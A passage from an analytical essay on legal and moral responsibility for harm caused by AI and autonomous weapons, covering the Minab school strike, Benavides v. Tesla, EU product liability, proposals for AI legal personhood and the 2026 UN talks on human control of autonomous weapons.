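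By September the accounts had changed. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays these findings, but its headline overstates them, because the officials described AI as only one of several contributing factors. No published investigation has established that software selected the school.

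Two other reports suggest that the necessary information was available but people did not use it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in a 2019 note that nobody acted on. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says three sources told CNN that staff, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated alerts in the target-development software to re-verify old intelligence.

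The school was not a military objective, so on the strict view the strike broke the rule of distinction. The American good-faith standard is unlikely to offer much of a defence, because the target was a fixed building that had been a school for about a decade and had a playground visible from above. Unlike the commander in the farm vehicle case, who had to judge moving traffic, the planners of this strike needed only a recent photograph. Just Security says the failure to keep the intelligence current is hard to reconcile with doing "everything feasible". The agency's analysts, the targeting officers at US Central Command, their lawyers and the commander who approved the strike shared responsibility for verification.

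Lawyers disagree about whether anyone committed a war crime. According to Just Security, the evidence falls well short of what Article 30 requires, because nobody in the chain appears to have known that the building was a school. Bo, however, argues in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that the failure to verify was so obvious, and the result so foreseeable, that it would be difficult to deny that those responsible at least consciously accepted the risk. Kumar reports that more than 100 international law experts based in the United States thought the strike could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless.

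Just Security has the better argument about Article 30. Without evidence of what people actually thought, an obvious failure shows only that they should have known, which is negligence. The alleged alerts could provide that evidence. An officer who dismissed a warning that the data were ten years old knew that the data might be wrong. Whether the officer knew of a serious risk to civilians depends on what the warning said and what else was on the screen. Knowing of that risk could be enough for recklessness, but it would not show that the officer was virtually certain of hitting a school.

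The UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. This is a crime under customary law, but the Rome Statute does not list it separately. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the finding, as reported, was against a state rather than an individual.

The interval between the missiles could matter too. Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the target after the first one hit. Airwars quotes a teacher who said the second missile arrived less than a minute later. If so, there was hardly time to reassess, and the missiles were probably launched as part of a single plan. Other accounts describe a longer gap, during which staff moved children to a prayer room and called their parents.

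Command responsibility would first require a crime by a subordinate. Just Security also doubts that commanders knew of the error or consciously disregarded clear information about it, but the Statute applies that test to civilian superiors. For military commanders, "should have known" is enough. A more realistic charge, which Just Security favours, is dereliction of duty under American military law. It covers negligence, without proof that anyone meant to hit a school, but applies only to members of the armed forces, so a civilian analyst could not be charged with it.

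The precedents do not suggest that prosecutions are likely. Kumar writes that after an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the US military accepted that some personnel had broken the rules but said that the label "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts. It imposed only minor discipline. The United States has also paid victims of other strikes without admitting wrongdoing.

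*Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) says that in October 2026 Pentagon officials planned to withhold the internal report until after the November midterm elections. The report may be the best evidence of who saw the alerts and what they understood, and therefore of whether anyone was reckless. The families do not have to wait for that evidence to pursue their case against the state, because the United States owes reparation if American forces failed to take feasible precautions, whichever officer was at fault.

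## When nobody is guilty: compensation and taking responsibility

In the innocent version of the farm vehicle case, the maker had tested the munition properly, scouts had seen no civilians and the attack was urgent. Nobody deserves blame, and on the American view of distinction nobody broke the law of war either. But six people are dead, and their families have probably lost much of their income. Someone who was not at fault could pay the families anyway, or volunteer to take responsibility. Legislators could make the machine a legal person that owes the money, or everyone could accept that nobody is responsible.

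### Paying without fault

Suppose a company sells 10,000 robot lawnmowers, and each year one of them injures somebody in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. Each injury costs $500,000. Under negligence law, the injured person bears the whole cost, because the company took reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company pays, and it can recover the money by charging each buyer $50 a year. Most buyers can afford $50, but a $500,000 loss would ruin most people. The buyers also benefit from the mowers, while the injured person may not.

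Strict liability can also lead companies to prevent injuries in ways that negligence law does not. A judge in a negligence case can ask whether the maker tested its mowers enough, but is unlikely to ask whether it should have sold half as many. A maker that has to pay for every injury has a reason to consider selling fewer.

Unfairness is a decisive objection to punishing people for harm they could not have prevented, but a much weaker objection to charging a business for the costs of an activity it profits from. Courts have long held people strictly liable for harm from explosives and straying cattle. Goetze thinks cattle are a particularly close comparison to autonomous machines, because they also wander about and do damage without anyone directing them.

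Product liability is narrower, because the claimant has to show that the product was defective. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product under the directive, except for free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but need not prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider the effects of any ability to keep learning after sale. The maker is also liable for defects caused by its own later updates, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

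Most families would be unable to prove a defect in a trained network, so the directive makes this easier. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test reports. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

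Two limits remain. First, a machine can kill someone without being defective. If a self-driving car is far safer than any human driver and still hits one cyclist in a billion miles, a court might find that it was as safe as people are entitled to expect. Second, a maker can normally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may remove this defence, but where they keep it, it protects makers in the cases that most resemble a true responsibility gap. The maker of the lift that learned to set off fire alarms might have used it successfully in 2004. The munition's maker could not have, because its own tests had shown that the munition misidentified vehicles.

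The directive covers makers, importers and some sellers, but not people who merely use a machine. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault-based claims against users as well. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims against users therefore still depend on each country's law.

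Product liability also does little for victims of war. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. Relatives sued both the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. An American appeals court rejected both sets of claims in 1992 because Congress had exempted combat from such lawsuits. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability. The families in the farm vehicle case would probably also have to rely on a government's willingness to pay, unless states created something like Crootof's war torts.

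### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and badly injured him. Stempel (2026) reports that the verdict against Tesla in August 2025 was the first by a federal jury over a fatal crash involving Autopilot.

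The claimants said the car had three design defects: Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, did not use a camera to check that they were watching the road, and had not built the car to brake for obstacles outside its lane. They also said Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but let the claims about design and warnings go ahead. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) quotes her reasoning that McGee's carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

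The jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee, who had already settled with the claimants, and 33% on Tesla.

| | Jury's estimate of the loss | Tesla's 33% share |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's estate | About $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Both | About $129 million | $42.6 million |

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the total to about $243 million.

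Tesla's main defence was that McGee alone caused the crash. In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) pointed out that he had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and argued that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that a car that brakes for obstacles outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing and cause a rear-end collision. Uber had given a similar reason for the one-second delay in the car that killed Elaine Herzberg.

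This answer is reasonable on braking but weaker on the other two features. Since 2017, General Motors had been selling a Cadillac with a hands-free system that worked only on mapped motorways and monitored the driver's face with a camera. Tesla can reply that the claimants' experts named no comparable car with all three features, and that the features might not have changed what McGee did. But if Autopilot had been designed not to work on that road, he would at least have had no reason to expect it to stop the car.

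It mattered a great deal that the victims were bystanders. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. If McGee had sued for his own injuries and a jury had divided the fault the same way, he would have received nothing in most American states. Product liability therefore protects the people around a machine better than its careless users.

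The division of fault also reduced what the victims could collect from Tesla, which under Florida's rules owed compensation only for its own third of the loss. Under the new European directive, a maker cannot reduce its liability by showing that another person contributed to the accident. Tesla would have owed the whole $129 million under that rule and could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee. The rule helps victims most when the careless user has no money.

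Unlike compensation without fault, the punitive damages require conduct comparable to manslaughter under Florida law. Before the trial, Bloom found that a reasonable jury could conclude that Tesla had acted "in reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and maximise profit (Fortune, 2025). The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury had found the driver primarily responsible. That objection isn't decisive, because a smaller contribution to an accident can be more culpable than a larger one. McGee was careless for a few moments, while Tesla decided over several years how to design and market a feature for a whole fleet. This doesn't settle whether Tesla's decisions were reckless, and Tesla says that a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages on nearly identical evidence in another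 case in 2025.

The size of the punitive award is also open to challenge. Florida normally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. Tesla argues that only its share of the compensation should count, which would put the cap at about $128 million, below the award. If the whole loss counts, the cap is about $387 million and the award is within it.

In February 2026 Bloom upheld the verdict, saying the evidence at trial "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in July.

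Tesla and the Chamber say that makers are not insurers of everyone whom reckless drivers hurt, and that large verdicts will discourage makers from adding safety features. The first point is correct about existing law, which is why the claimants had to prove a defect. The second is plausible for an unpredictable award of $200 million, but less so for ordinary compensation, which a maker can insure against and add to the price. Anyone who wants makers to pay for accidents that nobody could have prevented has to argue for true strict liability, which *Benavides* did not impose.

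### Taking responsibility voluntarily

Paying the families does not settle how they should regard the commander or what the commander owes them personally. Goetze therefore thinks that strict liability "simply solves the wrong problem." Someone could fill the moral gap by choosing to take responsibility, but it is unclear what that choice can achieve.

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior officer should accept in advance that others may blame and punish her for whatever an army's autonomous weapons do. In 2022 Maximilian Kiener rejected this proposal but defended a more modest one, under which people can make themselves *answerable* for harm that an AI system causes. He compares taking responsibility to giving consent. A patient can change what a surgeon may do just by saying that she consents to an operation. In the same way, a commander could acquire a duty to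 explain and respond by saying "I will answer for this", either before or after the harm.

Kiener's version is more convincing. Offering to accept blame cannot make the commander guilty, so families who know that she took every reasonable precaution could only pretend to blame her. But people often create duties for themselves by agreeing to take them on. Someone who promises to pay a friend's debt, for example, owes the money even though he never borrowed it.

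A person can sincerely accept the burdens that usually come with blame, but accepting them does not make her deserve blame. We can judge her sincerity by what she does next. A commander who meets the families, answers their questions and changes how her unit uses the munition has accepted many of those burdens. A minister has accepted none of them if he "takes full responsibility" on television and then refuses to release the test reports. The commander also needs access to the maker's records before she can explain to the families why the software classified a farm vehicle as armour.

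Companies can make binding promises to accept liability for harm their machines cause. In 2015 Volvo's chief executive said that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. The promise probably helped to sell cars, and it is easier to enforce than an offer to accept blame because it is an offer to pay.

A purely voluntary system fails when nobody volunteers. Goetze argues that some people ought to take responsibility even though they are not to blame. When a small child pours gravy over a cousin at dinner, we expect the parents to apologise and help clean up, and we think badly of them if they only scold the child, as a stranger might. Bernard Williams gave the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We try to comfort him, but we would find it strange if he felt no worse than a bystander.

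Goetze explains both cases with "moral entanglement". We are morally entangled with something when it is unclear where our agency ends and its behaviour begins. Parents shape their children, and engineers shape a system by choosing the training data and deciding when training is complete. If the system harms someone, the engineers have moral reasons to do much of what a guilty person would have to do, such as apologising, compensating the victims and explaining what happened. They can also correct the system, or may decide to give up military contracts. Entanglement also entitles them to some credit when the system does good, which strict liability cannot explain.

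This fits the munition's engineers quite well, and it explains how they could owe the families an apology without admitting wrongdoing. When the parents at the dinner apologize, they are saying roughly that the harm matters to them and that it is their job to put it right.

Two parts of the account are less convincing. Goetze holds that entanglement is stronger, and the duty more demanding, when the connection is more central to a person's identity. An engineer who lives for her work would owe the families more than a colleague who did the same work for the salary, and the families could reasonably reject that distinction. The appeal to unclear boundaries of agency is also doubtful. Suppose an inquiry showed exactly what Williams's driver did and that he could have done nothing else. He would no longer have reason to wonder about the limits of his agency, but he should probably still write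 to the parents. His reason seems to be that he was the one who hit the child, whether or not his part was unclear.

Another argument starts from people's freedom to act without interference:

1. People have this freedom only if they respect the same freedom in others and can be held to account when they do not.
2. A machine cannot do this, so it has no freedom of its own to act.
3. When someone uses a machine for her own purposes, she lends it her freedom.
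4. So she is responsible for what it does with that freedom, provided that the maker was not negligent.

The "user" is whoever chose to use the machine. For a driverless taxi, that is the taxi company, not the passenger, and in the farm vehicle case it is the army, not the operator who pressed the button. The argument has the advantage of giving the same answer for cars and weapons. It also does not depend on what the user foresaw, so an army could not escape responsibility by choosing an unpredictable weapon.

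But it is less clear what kind of responsibility the argument establishes. A passer-by might help an old man lift a sofa into a van, with no reason to suspect that the man is stealing it. The passer-by would have made the theft possible and acted freely. He should tell the owner what he saw, and he would have to return the sofa if he ended up with it. But he would not deserve blame, and neither does an army that used the munition with all reasonable care. The argument supports a duty to compensate and explain, much as Goetze's does, but it gives no better grounds for blame.

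### Making the machine the debtor

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, making the robots responsible for making good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter in 2018. They argued that the proposal overestimated what robots could do, and that neither existing model of personhood fitted, because treating a robot like a human being would suggest that it had human rights, and treating it like a company would presuppose that people direct it. The Parliament changed course in 2020 and said that AI systems have no legal personality.

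Idaho, Utah and North Dakota have all ruled out legal personhood for AI systems, North Dakota in 2023. Their statutes also refuse personhood to things like animals or rivers. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, found that AI systems are legally objects, not persons, everywhere that the law has ruled on the matter.

They also distinguish two kinds of legal person that the debate often confuses. A human being is a natural person, whose status the law recognises. A company is a fictional person, which the law creates to organise rights and debts between people. Only the second kind is relevant to compensation. A machine could in principle hold a bank account and be sued without anyone supposing that it had feelings or deserved a vote.

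Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, defend a limited status of this sort. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties, from which legislators can give each kind of machine only those that solve a problem. Their main case is a software agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it later causes a loss, the victim has nobody to sue. They compare the agent to a ship. When a ship's owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can seize the ship and sell it to pay for the damage it has caused.

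The comparison with ships is good, but it may show that legal personhood is unnecessary. Alexander and colleagues point out that a lawsuit "against" a ship does not make the ship a legal person. It lets the court decide who gets the property when the owner is absent or unknown. An American court once heard a case against 422 casks of wine. If legislators gave courts the same power over an ownerless agent's account and servers, a court could compensate the victim from those assets while still treating the agent as an object.

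For agents that do have owners, Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital *peculium*". In ancient Rome, a *peculium* was a fund that a slave owner could set aside for a slave to trade with, and creditors could normally claim no more than its value. The modern version would be registered capital or insurance for each agent. It would guarantee victims some money, but the Roman arrangement also protected the owner, and personhood could shield makers from liability in the same way.

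Suppose a maker registers a delivery robot as a legal person with $1 million, and the robot causes $6 million of harm. The families receive a sixth of what they have lost, and the maker keeps its profits. The limit also gives the maker less reason to be careful. Suppose $300,000 of extra testing would cut the chance of such an accident from 20% to 10%. A maker liable for all the harm saves $600,000 on average by testing, which is twice what the tests cost. A maker that can lose only the robot's $1 million saves $100,000 on average, so it will skip the tests if it thinks only of money.

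Ordinary companies can already do this through subsidiaries, and legislators tolerate it partly because limited liability encourages investment. But robot personhood would make it cheaper and could extend it to every machine a company sells. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use electronic persons to escape their own responsibilities. Software makes evasion easier still, because an agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials after a judgment, like the owners of a bankrupt firm who reopen it under another name. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and therefore discuss compulsory registration and deposits that an agent would forfeit for bad behaviour.

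To avoid the shield, Brensing (2026) proposes in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* that an AI system act through an operating company with a fixed purpose, and that people control a holding company above it that bears the ultimate liability. Brensing, who runs a project on rights for AI, says that a pilot with European limited companies is in development. The proposal is partly a response to the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who objected that companies run by algorithms would help people evade responsibility and carry on illicit business.

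If the holding company pays whatever the operating company cannot, victims are fully compensated, but they would be equally well protected if they could sue the holding company directly. If it does not pay, the victims bear the shortfall. The machine's personhood adds no money to the fund in either case. Victims need a rule that somebody must hold enough capital or insurance, and most countries already have such a rule for cars without treating cars as persons. Limited personhood might have other uses, such as letting agents make contracts in their own names, but it is a poor way to compensate accident victims.

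The munition would be an especially odd legal person, because it destroys itself in the attack. Any compensation would have to come from money the army had deposited for it, and the army could just as well pay the families directly.

### Accepting the gap

Peter Königs asked in 2022 why responsibility gaps would be bad if they existed. He considers the worry that they would have harmful consequences and Sparrow's argument that weapons which cause them would violate the ethics of war, and he thinks both fail. The worry about consequences looks smaller if insurance pays the victims and strict liability gives makers a reason to be careful, because it is then not obvious what practical good having someone to blame would do.

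Since 1974, New Zealand has had a state accident scheme that pays for the treatment of people injured in accidents and for most of their lost earnings, whether or not anyone was at fault. In return, injured people generally cannot sue for compensation. Nobody has to answer in a civil court for a great many injuries, and few New Zealanders regard this as an urgent moral problem.

Danaher's argument about the retribution gap only partly answers Königs, because the harm he warns of is scapegoating, which a government can avoid by protecting its junior officers and explaining the decision honestly.

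The victims' claim to an explanation is much stronger, and payment does not satisfy it. In 1994 Charles Vincent and colleagues published a survey of 227 British patients and relatives who were taking legal action over medical injuries. Besides money, many of them wanted to know what had happened and to prevent it from happening to somebody else. Most of them presumably thought that someone had been careless, so the survey is weaker evidence about accidents that victims regard as blameless. But New Zealand's experience also suggests that payment is not enough, because in the 1990s it created a commissioner to investigate patients' complaints even though the accident scheme was already paying for their injuries.

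Payment can even make explanations less likely, because a company that settles a claim usually admits nothing and often asks the other side to keep quiet. According to Stempel, similar earlier lawsuits against Tesla had ended without a trial. *Benavides* did go to trial, so Tesla had to defend its design choices in public.

Königs's question also assumes that we already know that nobody is to blame. In the farm vehicle case, the families see the same wreckage and hear the same official regrets whether nobody was at fault or the maker hid the test conditions and the commander ignored the tractors. An army that could announce a responsibility gap without an investigation would have a strong incentive to find one every time. The army could pay the six families within weeks, since payment need not depend on fault, but it should not ask them to accept that nobody was responsible until someone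 independent has read the test reports, the scouts' messages and the munition's log.

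## What international law requires of human control

No general treaty rule requires a person to approve each strike, so the commander and the operator of the munition broke no such rule by letting it choose its own target. But the law of war places its duties on states and people, and lawyers disagree about how much control people need to carry them out. Governments have discussed this at the United Nations since 2014. In September 2026 they agreed on a non-binding text that treats "control and human judgment" as necessary for using autonomous weapons lawfully.

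### Whether existing law implies control

Those who think that the law already demands human control can argue in four steps:

1. The rules on attack bind states and the people who plan or decide on attacks. They do not bind machines.
2. Some of these rules require people to judge particular circumstances, such as whether the civilian harm they expect would be excessive.
3. People can judge this only if they can roughly foresee what the weapon will do, and they can act on their judgment only if they can limit what it does.
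4. So the law already requires people to control a weapon's effects.

According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC's delegate told governments that the law does not necessarily demand direct human control over the weapon itself, but that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. For example, nobody can steer an ordinary artillery shell after firing it, but a competent gunner knows roughly where it will land and how large the explosion will be.

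The usual reply is that the law requires attacks to be lawful and leaves armies to decide how to achieve this. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) accepts that the principle of distinction limits when, where and how armies may use autonomous weapons, but argues that it cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. Older weapons such as naval and anti-vehicle mines support this reply, because they explode when something sets them off, without anyone approving the explosion. Treaties restrict both kinds of mine without banning them, so the law cannot always have required a person to decide at the moment of the strike.

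The reply is right about approval, but wrong if it means that only results count. The duty of precaution applies before an attack, whatever the weapon then hits, and a commander who has no idea what the weapon will do cannot properly make the necessary checks. Some control is therefore necessary, but people can exercise much of it before launch.

The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* interprets the duty to verify targets more strictly, arguing that it applies to the specific object under attack and not to the category it belongs to. Someone can know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van. In the farm vehicle case, the commander knew that armoured vehicles were lawful targets, but only the munition checked whether this vehicle was one.

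This argument is strong on what somebody must verify but less decisive on whether a machine may do the checking, since pilots have long relied on radar and electronic identification for part of it. People must do what is feasible, and the commander could have sent scouts or chosen a weapon with a video link. Given those options, relying on the munition's classifier in a district full of farm traffic was plainly not good enough.

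Campaigners also appeal to the Martens clause, which dates from 1899. In cases no treaty covers, the clause leaves civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Campaigners argue that letting machines choose whom to kill violates both the principles of humanity and public conscience. But the clause is a weak basis for a specific rule, because governments that disagree about autonomous weapons also disagree about what public conscience requires.

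### "Meaningful", "appropriate" and other wordings

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons review, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It wanted people to have such control over individual attacks. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude pressing a button whenever a computer says to, without understanding the situation. Heather Roff and the group's Richard Moyes later wrote that such control would require predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, a chance to act in time, and somebody to hold accountable.

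Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) proposed basing the rules on what a weapon's sensors respond to. A target profile is, roughly, the pattern of sensor data that leads a weapon to apply force. The munition's profile is "anything that scores above the threshold", which includes some farm vehicles. A commander who has read only that it attacks armoured vehicles knows what its makers wanted it to hit, but not its profile.

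The US government prefers the term "judgment", and since 2012 its directive on autonomous weapons has required designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The United States explained in a 2018 paper for the UN talks that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the setting, and that judgment does not require manual control. A commander who studies the area and then launches a munition has exercised judgment in this sense, even if nobody can call the munition back. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update to the directive, which may change this wording.

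In 2019 the UN expert group adopted eleven guiding principles, which the United States helped to draft, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. Under one of them, people must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Another deals with "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. The principles mention control only in connection with a responsible chain of human command, so they do not settle how much control people must have.

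### The draft of December 2025

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026 it had a mandate to formulate elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the result might or might not become a treaty. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft as the talks went on. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that an early version from November 2024 would have prohibited systems that armies used without human control and judgement.

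By 18 December 2025, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) had replaced the prohibition in its draft with a provisionally agreed statement that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was necessary to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons complied with international law. Pakistan had told the group in September 2025 that judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the army has taken feasible precautions. Control, it said, means being able to put those decisions into effect, for example by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target.

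"Context-appropriate" left open when people had to exercise this control. In 2025 the chair had asked governments whether it could be indirect and come before the system selected a target, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records. The draft did not expressly answer him, but it listed five measures that states "should" take:

- Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and has due regard for ethical considerations.
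- Make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- Prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention.
- Make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or neutralise itself.
- Keep it within a defined perimeter and restrict it to military objects.

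The munition does quite well on these measures, because it searches a limited area for a limited time, attacks only once and, if the maker froze its software, cannot change its own mission. Most of the measures limit where and for how long a weapon operates, but a weapon within those limits can still mistake a farm vehicle for an armoured one.

A separate prohibition in the draft fits the case much better. It banned the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. A commander who relied on "one in 100" in a district full of farm traffic had not anticipated the weapon's effects and had done little to limit them.

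Under the draft, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons, "since responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The army therefore could not answer the families by saying that the munition made the decision. But the sentence does not identify the person who is responsible. It also does not change the mental element of any crime, since individuals remain responsible "in accordance with applicable international law".

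The campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed the clause in a statement to the group in March 2026 but wanted it to go further, arguing that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. When applied to blame, this argument faces the same tracing objection as Matthias's, because an officer can be responsible for choosing to launch a weapon that she knew she could not control.

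### What the adopted report kept and cut

The group formally adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September 2026, although the chair had to "stop the clock" and the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day. The final text omitted many of the draft's safeguards. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh21, compared the report with a June draft that still contained most of the December provisions. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists further cuts. At a preparatory meeting the following week, the chair summarised what remained, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

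| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Human element | "Human judgement and control" is necessary for compliance with international law | "Control and human judgment" is necessary for compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict |
| Unforeseeable effects | No use where people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires | Gone |
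| Manufacture and transfer | States refrain from making, acquiring or transferring systems that nobody can use lawfully | Gone |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Gone |
| Number of engagements | People limit how many attacks a system can carry out by itself | Gone |
| Mission parameters | No significant change by the system without human intervention | Gone |
| Modified weapons | A new review after significant changes | Gone |
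| Design and development | The rules apply to design, development and use | References to design and development gone |
| Understanding | States ensure that people understand the system's capabilities, limits and effects | People must be able to understand its use and anticipated effects |
| Responsibility | Stays with states and people, because it cannot pass to machines | Measures on responsibility and accountability remain |

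Human Rights Watch does not list the sentence about transferring responsibility among the cuts, which suggests that it survived in some form. Whether it did matters little, because the 2019 principles already contain the same idea.

Delegations spent much of the last week discussing the new word order in the first row. In the old phrase, "human judgement and control", "human" describes both nouns. In the new one, "control and human judgment", it describes only "judgment", so a reader could take the control to be the machine's own. Portugal insisted that control must be inherently human. The United Kingdom answered that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army applies. Israel said the old phrase strongly suggested a demand for ongoing human control over the system. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the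 control.

Italy described the outcome as also allowing people to exercise this control "directly or indirectly", an addition that matters more than the word order. This answers the question the chair asked in 2025. Choosing the area, target type and time limit before launch can count as control, so the report does not require a human in the loop.

One proposal would have gone further by requiring that people remain able to act on their judgment throughout the operation. Singapore objected that a system defending against incoming missiles has only seconds to respond, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. This is a good objection for air defence but a weak one for a munition that spends up to half an hour looking for a target. A rule that varied with the time available could have required a recall link for the munition but not for the missile defence system.

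Of the clauses removed, the prohibition on unforeseeable effects matters most for a case like the farm vehicle. Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not make lawful use depend on foreseeing a weapon's effects. The United States thought the clause duplicated another, under which armies may use these weapons only in accordance with the law. Austria was baffled, since the clause had long been in the text without objection and, in its view, fully reflected existing law.

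The clause required only as much anticipation as humanitarian law already does, so Israel's point, which would be a good answer to a demand for perfect foresight, does not apply to it. If either the American or the Austrian account is correct, deleting the clause changed nobody's obligations. The ICRC (2026) had valued the clause because it applied the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks specifically to autonomous weapons. A prosecutor or reviewing lawyer must now make that connection without the clause.

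The report also lost a provision that states had added after December, which required these weapons to operate in a predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable way. Russia, India and Israel complained that some of the terms were unclear. A delegate from the University of Nottingham then offered definitions, defining traceability, for example, as recording, preserving and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Turkey objected that absolute predictability is unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it. Pakistan had the stronger argument, because a commander who knows the error rate can decide where not to use the munition. The loss of traceability could matter most to the families, because without a log nobody can tell them what the munition detected.

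The chair removed the provision on manufacture and transfer for a different reason. In another session of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. He left the subject for possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the decision. The clause on mission parameters seems to have stayed in the text longer, since Turkey was still commenting on it on the final evening. France later named it among the missing elements.

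Human Rights Watch blames "certain states", including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text. The American position on design and development is somewhat surprising, because the Pentagon's own directive expressly covers the design, development and testing of autonomous weapons (see the annotated copy in CNAS 2023). But a government can accept a rule for itself without wanting other countries to hold it to that rule.

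Another cut may be less serious than it looks. Human Rights Watch says the final text refers only to humanitarian law, whereas earlier versions covered all international law. The chair's phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", is slightly broader than humanitarian law. Bangladesh had wanted the broad version so that human rights law, the law on the use of force and international criminal law would clearly be included, though these apply whether or not the report mentions them. The narrower wording means the report offers little guidance on police or border guards using autonomous weapons outside a war, but the CCW itself deals only with armed conflict.

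### Which weapons the report covers

Paragraph 25 of the adopted report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator, resulting in loss of life. Some systems are harder to classify under this description than the munition.

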